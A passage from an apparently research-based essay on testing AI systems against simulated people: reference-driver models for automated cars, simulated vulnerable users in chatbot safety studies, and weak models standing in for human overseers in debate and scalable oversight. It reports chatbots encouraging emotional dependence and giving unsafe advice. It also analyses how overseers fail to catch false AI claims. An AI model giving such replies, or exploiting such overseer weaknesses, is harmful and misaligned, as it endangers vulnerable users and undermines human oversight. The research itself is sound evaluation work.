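The automated system is far better than either person until its detection range falls to 30 m. It then does worse than the faster person but still better than the slower one. The impaired system therefore passes only if the reference driver takes more than 1.2 seconds to respond.

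Modeling an average driver can hide crashes that slower drivers would have. If half of drivers respond in 0.6 seconds and half in 1.5, a model with the average response time of 1.05 seconds stops in time, even though the slower half would crash. Scanlon and colleagues used a single response time for each crash and note that other settings could represent different levels of performance.

### The UN's competent and careful driver

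In Europe, the law includes a reference driver for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on the highway without constant supervision. Where UN Regulation No. 157 gives no specific requirement, these systems must minimize risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, according to the text Lexploria reproduces.

Annex 3 of the regulation provides two models of this driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how both models respond when another car cuts in.

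The competent and careful driver model does not react to the other car until that car moves more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane. The model then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. It brakes only if the cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds, and it takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a collision is possible but not imminent, and at up to 6 m/s² when one is imminent.

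Small differences in braking can change the result as much as response time does. If two drivers both respond to the obstacle 50 m ahead after 1.15 seconds, the one who brakes like the competent and careful model hits it at about 8.9 m/s, while the one who brakes like NIEON stops about 0.2 m short.

Olleja and colleagues tested the UN models on 38 near-crashes recorded by cameras and radar in volunteers' cars during a large US study. In each one, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers replaced the driver's braking with each model's response and kept the other car on its recorded path. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

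The competent and careful model usually braked later than the real driver, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and crashed three times. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model waits 1.15 seconds before braking, no matter how sudden the lane change is. By the time it can brake, a car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s is about 0.95 m from the center of its lane, while a car moving at 1.5 m/s is 2.1 m away.

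The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash but typically braked 0.7 seconds before the real driver. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

The real drivers avoided every crash partly because the study used only near-crashes. But this selection probably doesn't explain the competent and careful model's failures, because only three of the initial 685 events were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, so they were unlikely to be unusually competent or careful.

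An automated system can pass despite crashing where ordinary people would not if the reference driver it is compared with responds too late. A reference driver that responds too early can make the test unfairly strict, because crashes that no person could have prevented may count as preventable.

This 2025 journal article is the strongest independent evidence on either benchmark. Markkula has also worked with Waymo's researchers on *Looking for an out*, but here he tested the UN's models. There seems to be no comparable independent test of NIEON.

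Manufacturers may increasingly choose the reference driver. A proposed change to UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general comparator. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, and regulators would not presume that any one approach is better. A manufacturer could then choose a driver its system is likely to beat, so it should also have to report results for faster and slower drivers.

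Some tests avoid the choice by using only physics. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts obstacles into the path of AI driving models and counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent it. With half a second's warning, 22% of the cases in one dataset and 28% in another were unavoidable. This method doesn't identify which collisions a careful person would have avoided.

### Glances away from the road

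NIEON and the UN's driver models assume a driver who never looks away from the road, and Olleja and colleagues left out near-crashes in which distraction played a part. A researcher can study glances by simulating the same event with the driver's response delayed until the glance ends. The NTSB studied glances in a single crash when it compared the distracted Tempe operator with an attentive one. *Knowing When to Move* cites a more general braking model that other researchers fitted to real crashes and near-crashes, with and without glances away from the road.

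The length of a glance away from the road can matter more for injuries than for the number of crashes. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers with a 1.0-second response spend a fifth of their time looking away, and the obstacle in the braking example appears at a random moment. If each glance lasts 2 seconds, about 19% of drivers crash, and a quarter of those who were looking away hit the obstacle at the full 20 m/s because they reach it before they start braking. If the drivers take twice as many glances, each lasting 1 second, about 19% still crash, but the fastest impact is 16 m/s.

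A study that only counts collisions would miss this difference. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* avoids this by also recording how long drivers were distracted and how much energy each collision released.

It is also unrealistic to assume that removing one distraction will make drivers watch the road. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study by Flannagan and colleagues in which drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to do something else distracting. Banning phones would therefore prevent fewer crashes than a comparison with fully attentive drivers suggests.

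### How other road users would have reacted

How one driver behaves can affect what other drivers do. In Olleja and colleagues' reruns, the car that cut in completed its recorded movement whatever the driver model did. A real driver in that car might have noticed the other car braking, or failing to brake, and turned back.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimates what would have happened if Waymo's test operators had not taken over from the automated system. Such an estimate can be wrong if other drivers in the simulation only repeat their recorded movements. In the paper's example, the automated car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulation lets the automated car keep slowing while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two collide,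 although the driver behind would probably have braked.

Waymo's researchers first ran each case with the recorded paths. If the vehicles overlapped, the researchers replaced the other road user's path with the output of a model of human collision avoidance. Over 6.1 million miles, they counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, so more than half of the total depends on simulation. The model of other road users gives only one response to each situation, although a slightly slower response could turn a near miss into a collision.

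In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car. The Chandler comparison with NIEON left out such crashes. Kusano and colleagues don't count them as collisions in their test either, though they include them when measuring serious injuries. They reason that the system and NIEON would have the same outcome, but that may not be true if one brakes earlier or harder. The Waymo car was already stationary in eight of the 14 crashes and braking in only two, so sudden braking probably explains few of them.

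Simulators that learn from recorded driving can make other road users too helpful. These "world models" generate video of what happens next, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether they reproduce collisions. People watch the generated clips without knowing which model made them and record whether a collision occurs. If it doesn't, they record what prevented it: the other road user moved aside or vanished, the car left its assigned path, or the scene stopped moving. An automated system tested in such a simulator could appear to avoid a crash that the simulator had removed.

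### Failures that old crashes don't contain

Every crash in the Chandler study is one that people failed to avoid, so replacing a driver could only keep the number of collisions the same or reduce it. The study can't reveal situations that people handle easily but an automated system does not. Near-crashes have the opposite bias, because people avoided a collision in all of them and a replacement can't do better. A fair comparison needs crashes, near-crashes and uneventful driving.

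The Chandler crashes also involved only human drivers, so they contain none of the failures that automation introduces. None of them is like the Tempe crash, in which an automated system and its distracted supervisor both failed. The reruns also omitted most of the surrounding traffic and used only one reconstruction of each crash, even when the records left the details uncertain.

A larger set of scenarios helps but is still incomplete. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on road tests in which an operator had taken over. Their existing scenarios didn't cover 106, or 25%. Many of the missing cases involved cars leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. The company added scenarios for them, but the review could reveal only gaps that road testing had exposed.

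Neither Waymo study tested failures such as a broken sensor. Kusano and colleagues leave these to separate tests, although they reran all their scenarios in simulated light fog. A researcher could add such failures to a reconstructed crash by rerunning the simulation with a shorter detection range or a slower computer. In the braking example, the automated system stops in time only if it detects the obstacle at least 32.6 m away. If fog shortens the detection range, the simulation must also reduce the reference driver's visibility, but a dirty sensor impairs only the automated system.

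## Simulated patients and vulnerable users

The ethical case for simulation is strongest when the person at risk is a child, has delusions or suicidal thoughts, or knows too little medicine to notice bad advice. Researchers can test a chatbot on a simulated suicidal teenager without exposing a real one to harmful replies, and can vary how ill the simulated teenager is or how much they reveal. Researchers can base driver models on measured response times, but they have much less data on how people in distress talk to chatbots, so these simulated users depend heavily on clinicians' judgment.

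### Teenagers who hold back or push back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each giving the teenager's history, the support available and facts that could come out later. At least one other clinician reviewed each scenario. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges.

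To vary the teenager's behavior, the researchers ran a conversation up to a decision point, copied it, and continued each copy with a different reply. When a chatbot asked about something the teenager hadn't mentioned, such as access to a dangerous substance, the teenager said it plainly, gave some details, hinted at it or denied it. When a chatbot suggested outside help, the teenager accepted or declined. When a chatbot refused a request, the teenager accepted the refusal, rephrased the request or used emotional pressure. The scenarios had 983 versions.

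Copying the conversation protects well against user drift, because the teenager has said exactly the same things in each copy before the split. Drift can still happen after the split, for instance if a teenager instructed to decline help also starts to sound more desperate. The comparison also leaves out conversations in which the chatbot never offered help, which may be the worst ones.

Another language model judged the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time with no added instructions, and 24.9% of the time with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbots to put safety first. The prompt reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases with or without it.

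The table shows how many percentage points the teenager's behavior added to the failure rate.

| Teenager's behavior | Type of failure | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes back on a limit | Diagnosing a mental illness | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Pushes back on a limit | Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Pushes back on a limit | Giving medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
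| Declines outside help | Encouraging emotional dependence | 17.6 | 1.6 |

How much the teenager disclosed mattered less for these failures, but most involved a chatbot doing something it shouldn't. Disclosure probably matters more for noticing danger. Some chatbots save the reasoning they produce before a reply. In that reasoning, they treated a warning sign as a safety concern 89% of the time after a full disclosure and 79% after a partial one. When they recognized a risk but didn't plan every step the criterion called for, 58% of replies still failed, compared with 66% when they missed the risk.

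A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of about nine versions of that scenario, so the overall failure rate of 43.3% is higher than the rate per conversation. If a chatbot failed in 6% of versions, independently of each other, it would fail at least one of nine with probability $1 - 0.94^9$, or about 43%. The versions are not independent, so the rate per conversation is higher than 6%. In the conversations that compared accepting help with declining it, the rates were 19.9% for accepting and 23.7% for declining.

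### Delusions, mania and depression

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six user aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Three psychiatrists wrote the 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10.

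Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they rose as conversations went on. The chatbots scored significantly lower with simulated healthy adults who had the same six aims, which suggests that the aims alone don't explain the result.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Claude models also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.90. They still call it the safest, but they compare its new score with the other chatbots' old ones. A fair comparison would require testing all nine chatbots with GPT-5 as the user and judge.

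In another experiment, the researchers found the first chatbot reply to score 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one, and continued both versions. The chatbot's next five replies scored 0.41 points lower on average after the safer reply. This improvement was small but didn't fade significantly over those five turns. The simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure in both versions, so a real user might respond quite differently to the safer reply.

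A fixed script avoids some of these problems. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 messages, in which a user slides from mildly strange experiences into psychotic ideas. The user can't drift because every model receives the same words. But the user also gets worse even if the chatbot says something that would have helped. Severity rises with conversation length, so a late failure could be due to either.

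Separate personas for each level of severity would solve this, if the levels are distinct. *TalkDep* (2025) built 12 personas with different severities of depression. Clinicians rated them 3.92 out of 5 on average for qualities such as their symptoms and how they interacted, but neighboring levels were sometimes hard to tell apart. Researchers should therefore compare levels that are far apart, such as mild and severe.

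### What clinicians can check

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) checked its simulated people with depression or anxiety by having them complete standard clinical questionnaires for their conditions, and all scored in the severe or clinical range. This works as a manipulation check, but a model told that it is severely depressed can give the expected answers without talking like a depressed person.

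Clinicians can judge how realistic a simulated conversation is. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate how easily they could imagine a real person sending each message. The average rating was 4.15 out of 5, and 1% of ratings were "clearly artificial". Mock and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Terra to play the teenagers after clinicians rated its conversations "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. The clinicians didn't know which model had produced each conversation.

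These ratings show that the messages are believable, not that real patients would typically send them. Clinicians mostly meet patients in appointments and may never see what those patients type to a chatbot. The 27 doctors also read one exchange at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a user stayed consistent from one exchange to the next. Of the ten who gave a specialty, none was a psychiatrist. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated patients with depression to human ones and found differences in behavior that earlier work had largely overlooked.

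Clinicians also disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a test of mental health chatbots, reports that clinicians found its simulated users highly realistic but rated the chatbots' safety inconsistently. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the reliability of a single doctor's rating was 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging several ratings helps. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

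$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If one doctor's rating has a reliability of $\rho$ = 0.31, the average of three doctors' ratings has a reliability of 0.57, and the average of nine has 0.80. Most of the exchanges in the study had only one rating. The automated judge agreed with individual doctors (correlation 0.49) slightly better than the doctors agreed with each other (0.41), but that is a low standard.

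### The Oxford trial of medical advice

None of these studies compared the simulated users with real people in the same conversations. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for people with little medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

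The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a health website. Participants chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later replaced the participants with simulated ones.

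| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a language model were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

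GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. People then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. About 29 points were lost because the model didn't get the right information or misinterpreted it, and at least 31 more because people left out relevant conditions it had named.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. Two people gave GPT-4o almost the same description of a terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. People also had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions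 per conversation, only about a third of them correct.

For the simulated version, GPT-4o played the patient. Its prompt contained the scenario, a statement that the patient had no medical knowledge, and instructions to use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It had ten conversations about each scenario with each model, 300 in total. The simulated patients reproduced roughly half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing a response. They also varied far too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

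To find out whether the simulation at least predicted which scenarios people would find hard, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to the scores for each scenario:

$$\text{human score} = c + k \times \text{simulated score}$$

If $k$ is 1, people score 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients score 10 points higher. If $k$ is 0, the simulated score gives no information about people's scores.

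| Model | $k$ for choosing a response | $k$ for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The results in the first column are a little less bad than they look, because $k$ can be low even when the simulation separates hard scenarios from easy ones perfectly. For example, if people scored 20% on every scenario where simulated patients scored 0%, and 70% on every scenario where simulated patients scored 100%, $k$ would be only 0.5. This doesn't explain the values near zero in the second column, although the margins of error are wide with only ten scenarios per model.

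Medical exam questions were no better as predictors. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

The trial tested one simulated patient, which used a short prompt and a 2024 model. A simulated patient with properly limited knowledge might better predict how people behave, especially if it also forgot to mention symptoms. The chatbots were also from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' gains would carry over to the people using them.

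*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) responds to the trial by testing whether chatbots ask key questions before giving advice, as doctors do. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients in which doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 from the referral letter and the patient's account alone. Testing chatbots this way requires a simulated patient who withholds information until asked.

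The format of a test can also produce failures. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute a separate finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They object that the test forced the chatbot to pick from four options and stopped it from asking questions. Their objection doesn't apply to Bean and colleagues' trial, in which people and chatbots could write freely.

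### Changes over weeks

A text persona can represent what a vulnerable person says, such as a hint about suicide, a false belief or a refusal to tell a parent. It is much less clear that the persona can represent how the conversation changes that person. The conversations described above last 10 to 30 user messages, about one sitting, while delusions and dependence can build up over weeks.

Delusions are especially hard to simulate because people hold on to them despite the evidence. If the model playing the patient is instructed never to give up the belief, the test can't show whether the chatbot weakened it. Without that instruction, the model may drop the belief at the first objection, just as simulated pupils corrected their answers after any criticism. In either case, the result would reflect the prompt or the model's default behavior.

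Dependence builds up through things that happen outside the conversation. Suppose that a person's dependence on a chatbot on day $t$ is $b_t$. Each day's conversation adds an amount $g$, and friends, sleep and treatment remove a fraction $\lambda$ of what was there before:

$$b_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,b_t + g$$

Two people start at 0 and have identical conversations, with $g$ = 1. One has plenty of support, with $\lambda$ = 0.2, and the other has little, with $\lambda$ = 0.05. After one day, both are at 1. After 30 days, the first is at about 5 and the second at about 16. The equation and the numbers are only illustrative. Nobody could distinguish these two people from a transcript of the first day, and a language model has no friends or sleep from which to estimate $\lambda$.

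Running the simulation for longer doesn't solve this. *Deep Persona* (2026), which proposes a more detailed way to build simulated patients, notes that existing methods still struggle to keep a persona psychologically coherent over long interactions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites research in which delusional language increased over long simulated conversations. But language models tend to continue in the style of the text so far, so this increase doesn't necessarily show how a person's beliefs would change.

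### From harmful replies to harmed users

A failed test shows that a particular version of a chatbot gave a harmful reply to a particular input. This is useful even if the simulated user is unrealistic, because a real person who typed the same words could get the same reply. The developer can fix the problem without knowing how common it is.

Estimating how many people would be harmed takes two more quantities. If $x$ is a type of conversation, the share of all conversations that end in harm caused by a bad reply is

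$$\sum_x P(x)\; P(\text{bad reply} \mid x)\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{bad reply}, x)$$

Simulations measure how often a model fails, but not how often the situation arises or how often a failure leads to harm. The 52% failure rate for indirect signs of suicide risk is therefore compatible with very different rates of harm. If one conversation in 1,000 contained such signs and one bad reply in 100 led to harm, about five conversations in a million would end in harm. If the signs appeared in one conversation in 10,000 and one bad reply in 1,000 led to harm, the rate would be about one in 19 million.

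Even the middle factor may not carry over to real users. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed the simulated users to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail, and a conversation could end as soon as it did. They call their results a "risk floor" because real patients are more varied than 30 profiles. Real patients would probably expose other kinds of failure. But most real users aren't trying to make a chatbot fail, so their failure rate could easily be lower than in the study.

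The tested chatbot can also differ from the one people use. Mock and colleagues, like Weilnhammer and colleagues, used developer interfaces, which may lack the safety filters and memory of the consumer products. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested the public versions of companion chatbots with simulated suicide crises. This is closer to what users experience, though a company can change its product without telling the researchers.

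### Evidence from real people

Researchers can gather some of the missing evidence without putting vulnerable people at risk, most easily by interviewing those who work with them. For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners about chatbots' replies to young people in risky situations. Practitioners can point out that a safe-looking reply, such as a flat refusal, may be wrong for a frightened child, though they can't say how often it would do harm.

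Real conversations show what people actually write. *DelusionEval* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of chatbots and delusions because none used them. Researchers can ask people to donate their chat histories, and can wait to ask until someone has recovered from a psychotic episode. People who donate may have had unusually bad experiences, so their records are better for making personas realistic than for estimating how common harm is. Bean and colleagues published the conversations from their trial, and in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), experts rated 12 of them for communication skills. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other to hostility.

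Larger sets of records can show how common a type of conversation is. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyzed 116,890 anonymized sessions with an online symptom checker, including what users said they planned to do next. Researchers could use such records to estimate $P(x)$ for medical questions, but to estimate the probability of harm they would also need to find out what happened to the users.

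Low-risk trials can measure how people respond to what a chatbot tells them. Bean and colleagues' participants were adults who gave informed consent and only imagined having the symptoms, so a wrong answer couldn't hurt them, but they also felt none of the fear or urgency of a real emergency. Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots in more realistic conditions once they do well in trials like this one. The University of Oxford (2026) compares this to the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass.

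A trial with vulnerable people is easier to justify when it adds a protection than when it removes one. If teenagers who already use a chatbot and their parents agree, researchers could randomly give the teenagers either the usual version or one with the teen-aware prompt, while clinicians watch both groups for signs of danger. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than before. Following both groups for several weeks would show whether the prompt makes real teenagers any less dependent.

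## Weaker models in place of human overseers

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, so a person who can't tell good answers from bad ones may reward the wrong behavior. This becomes more likely as the systems improve. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an AI agent working on its own. Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

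To test methods of overseeing future AI systems before those systems exist, researchers have a weak language model judge a stronger one. The weak model stands in for the human overseer and the strong one for the future system. Researchers can change the difference in ability by swapping either model, and they can count the judge's mistakes by using questions with known answers. But a weaker model's gaps in knowledge differ from a person's, which made it a poor simulated novice and could make it a poor simulated overseer too.

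### Debate and consultancy

Most of these tests compare consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate could still become too long or too sophisticated for a person to follow.

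*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an early large test from Google DeepMind, used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the strong model could read an article, while the judge saw only quotations from it. Five tasks covered maths, logic, science and general knowledge without hidden information, and one included images. The strong model, Gemini Pro 1.5, argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

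Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Debate improved on the judge answering alone mainly when an article was hidden from the judge, and letting the judge read the article raised accuracy further. On the five text tasks without hidden information, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. Debate apparently helps only judges that are weaker than the debaters but still able to use their arguments.

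Beating consultancy is also a weak test in this design. The consultant was assigned the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. In a second version, the consultant argued for its own answer, which was right on 84% of the questions in those five tasks, so always agreeing would score 84%. The judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When one debater chose its side and another opposed it, the judges caught many more wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer right ones.

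### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) didn't assign sides. One copy of the strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and software could check every solution.

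The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
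| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

In these results, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 31%, and otherwise mostly summarized what the critic had written. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, since in the first two rows debate helped across a gap of 8.5 points but not across 13.2.

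Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped, and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. They also found that the whole benefit came from the critic's first message, with no gain from further rebuttals.

### Whether weak models err as people do

Neither of these studies included human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on 507 people and several models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

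People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's low starting point makes its improvement look larger, and with about 100 people per condition, chance could explain the 9-point gap between the final scores. Another group, which read debates before a group discussion, went from 52.0% to 63.0%. That rise was not statistically significant by itself, but it was in the same direction, so debate probably helps people, though by an uncertain amount.

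The models' results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to below 48%. But these models started far ahead of the people, so they had less room to improve and were poor substitutes for someone who doesn't know the subject.

Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by prompting the models to hold a general belief about each topic, with half of the beliefs true and half false. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%. GPT-4o then improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, so the claim in the paper's title doesn't hold for every model. The false beliefs were also very strong. When prompted with one, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement only 13% of the time, and 8% after the debate. A model may treat an assigned belief as an instruction,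 so the test may measure obedience as well as judgment.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, an earlier comparison by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. With debate, model judges without personas had almost the same accuracy as people, at 69.8%, and those with personas based on different people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

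Models given personas were 8.4 points more accurate than people, which Rahman and colleagues see as a sign that such models could be good supervisors. However, this gap made them a worse simulation of human supervisors than the models without personas. The models without personas matched people's average accuracy but may have misjudged different claims than people did.

### Confirmation bias

People tend to favor information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), so an overseer who expects an AI system to be right may look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two experiments where participants knew that a language model was usually but not always right.

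In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, then talked with the model and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model was right on three of the four questions, so people would have reached 75% by always agreeing with it.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Kenton and colleagues' model judges also caught more errors when they saw both sides, but unlike the people, they became less accurate when the stronger model was right.

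The second experiment gave 106 people about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 questions. Half also received research suggestions written by the model. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, again no better than agreeing with the model every time. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after research, even when those answers were wrong.

A small model may not share human overseers' confirmation bias. It has no earlier experience of the system it is judging, and it doesn't spend 20 minutes searching for evidence unless the researcher gives it the tools and instructions to do so. It may still agree too readily, as Kenton and colleagues' judges did, but for other reasons. The remedy depends on the cause, so hiding the system's answer until the overseer has formed an opinion might reduce confirmation bias in people but not help with a model that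 accepts arguments because they are fluent.

A researcher could test whether a weaker model shares a bias of human judges by telling half of the judges, both human and model, that the system is usually right and telling the rest nothing about its record. If this changes people's verdicts but not the model's, the model lacks the bias.

Using weak models in place of human overseers can also make human oversight look worse than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues concluded that people probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. A weaker model trained on similar text has less of this knowledge to contribute. The human advantage will also shrink as AI systems learn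 more, so success with today's systems may not last.

### Two rates of overseer error

A researcher can specify how the overseer fails instead of choosing a model that is generally weak. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an overseer who questions an AI system and checks some of the details it supplies. In the main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks a requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares the recorded times.

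The organizer may do the check correctly but happen to pick a requirement that the faulty schedule meets. Let $e$ be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The organizer may also misread the times, so let $h$ be the highest chance of doing a check wrongly. Both failures lower $d$, the chance that the person corrects an error, in the earlier formula for team accuracy.

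Suppose the overseer accepts a claim only if it passes all of $k$ checks, and errors in different rounds are independent. A false claim passes one round with probability at most $e + h$, so it survives all of them with probability at most

$$(e+h)^k$$

With $e = 0.3$ and five rounds, raising $h$ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises this limit from about 1% to about 8%. The simple sum is slightly too pessimistic, because it counts twice the cases where the overseer both picks an uninformative check and carries it out wrongly. Zhang and colleagues' own limit for each round is

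$$1-(1-h)(1-e) = e+h-eh$$

This gives 0.7% and 3.5% after five rounds. Either way, tripling the overseer's mistakes makes the limit at least five times as high.

### Repeated mistakes

The calculation fails if the overseer keeps making the same mistake. Suppose that 10% of overseers misunderstand the schedule's time format and pass every check, while the other 90% never make a mistake. The average value of $h$ is still 0.1. But a false claim now survives five rounds with probability

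$$0.9 \times 0.3^5 + 0.1 \approx 0.102$$

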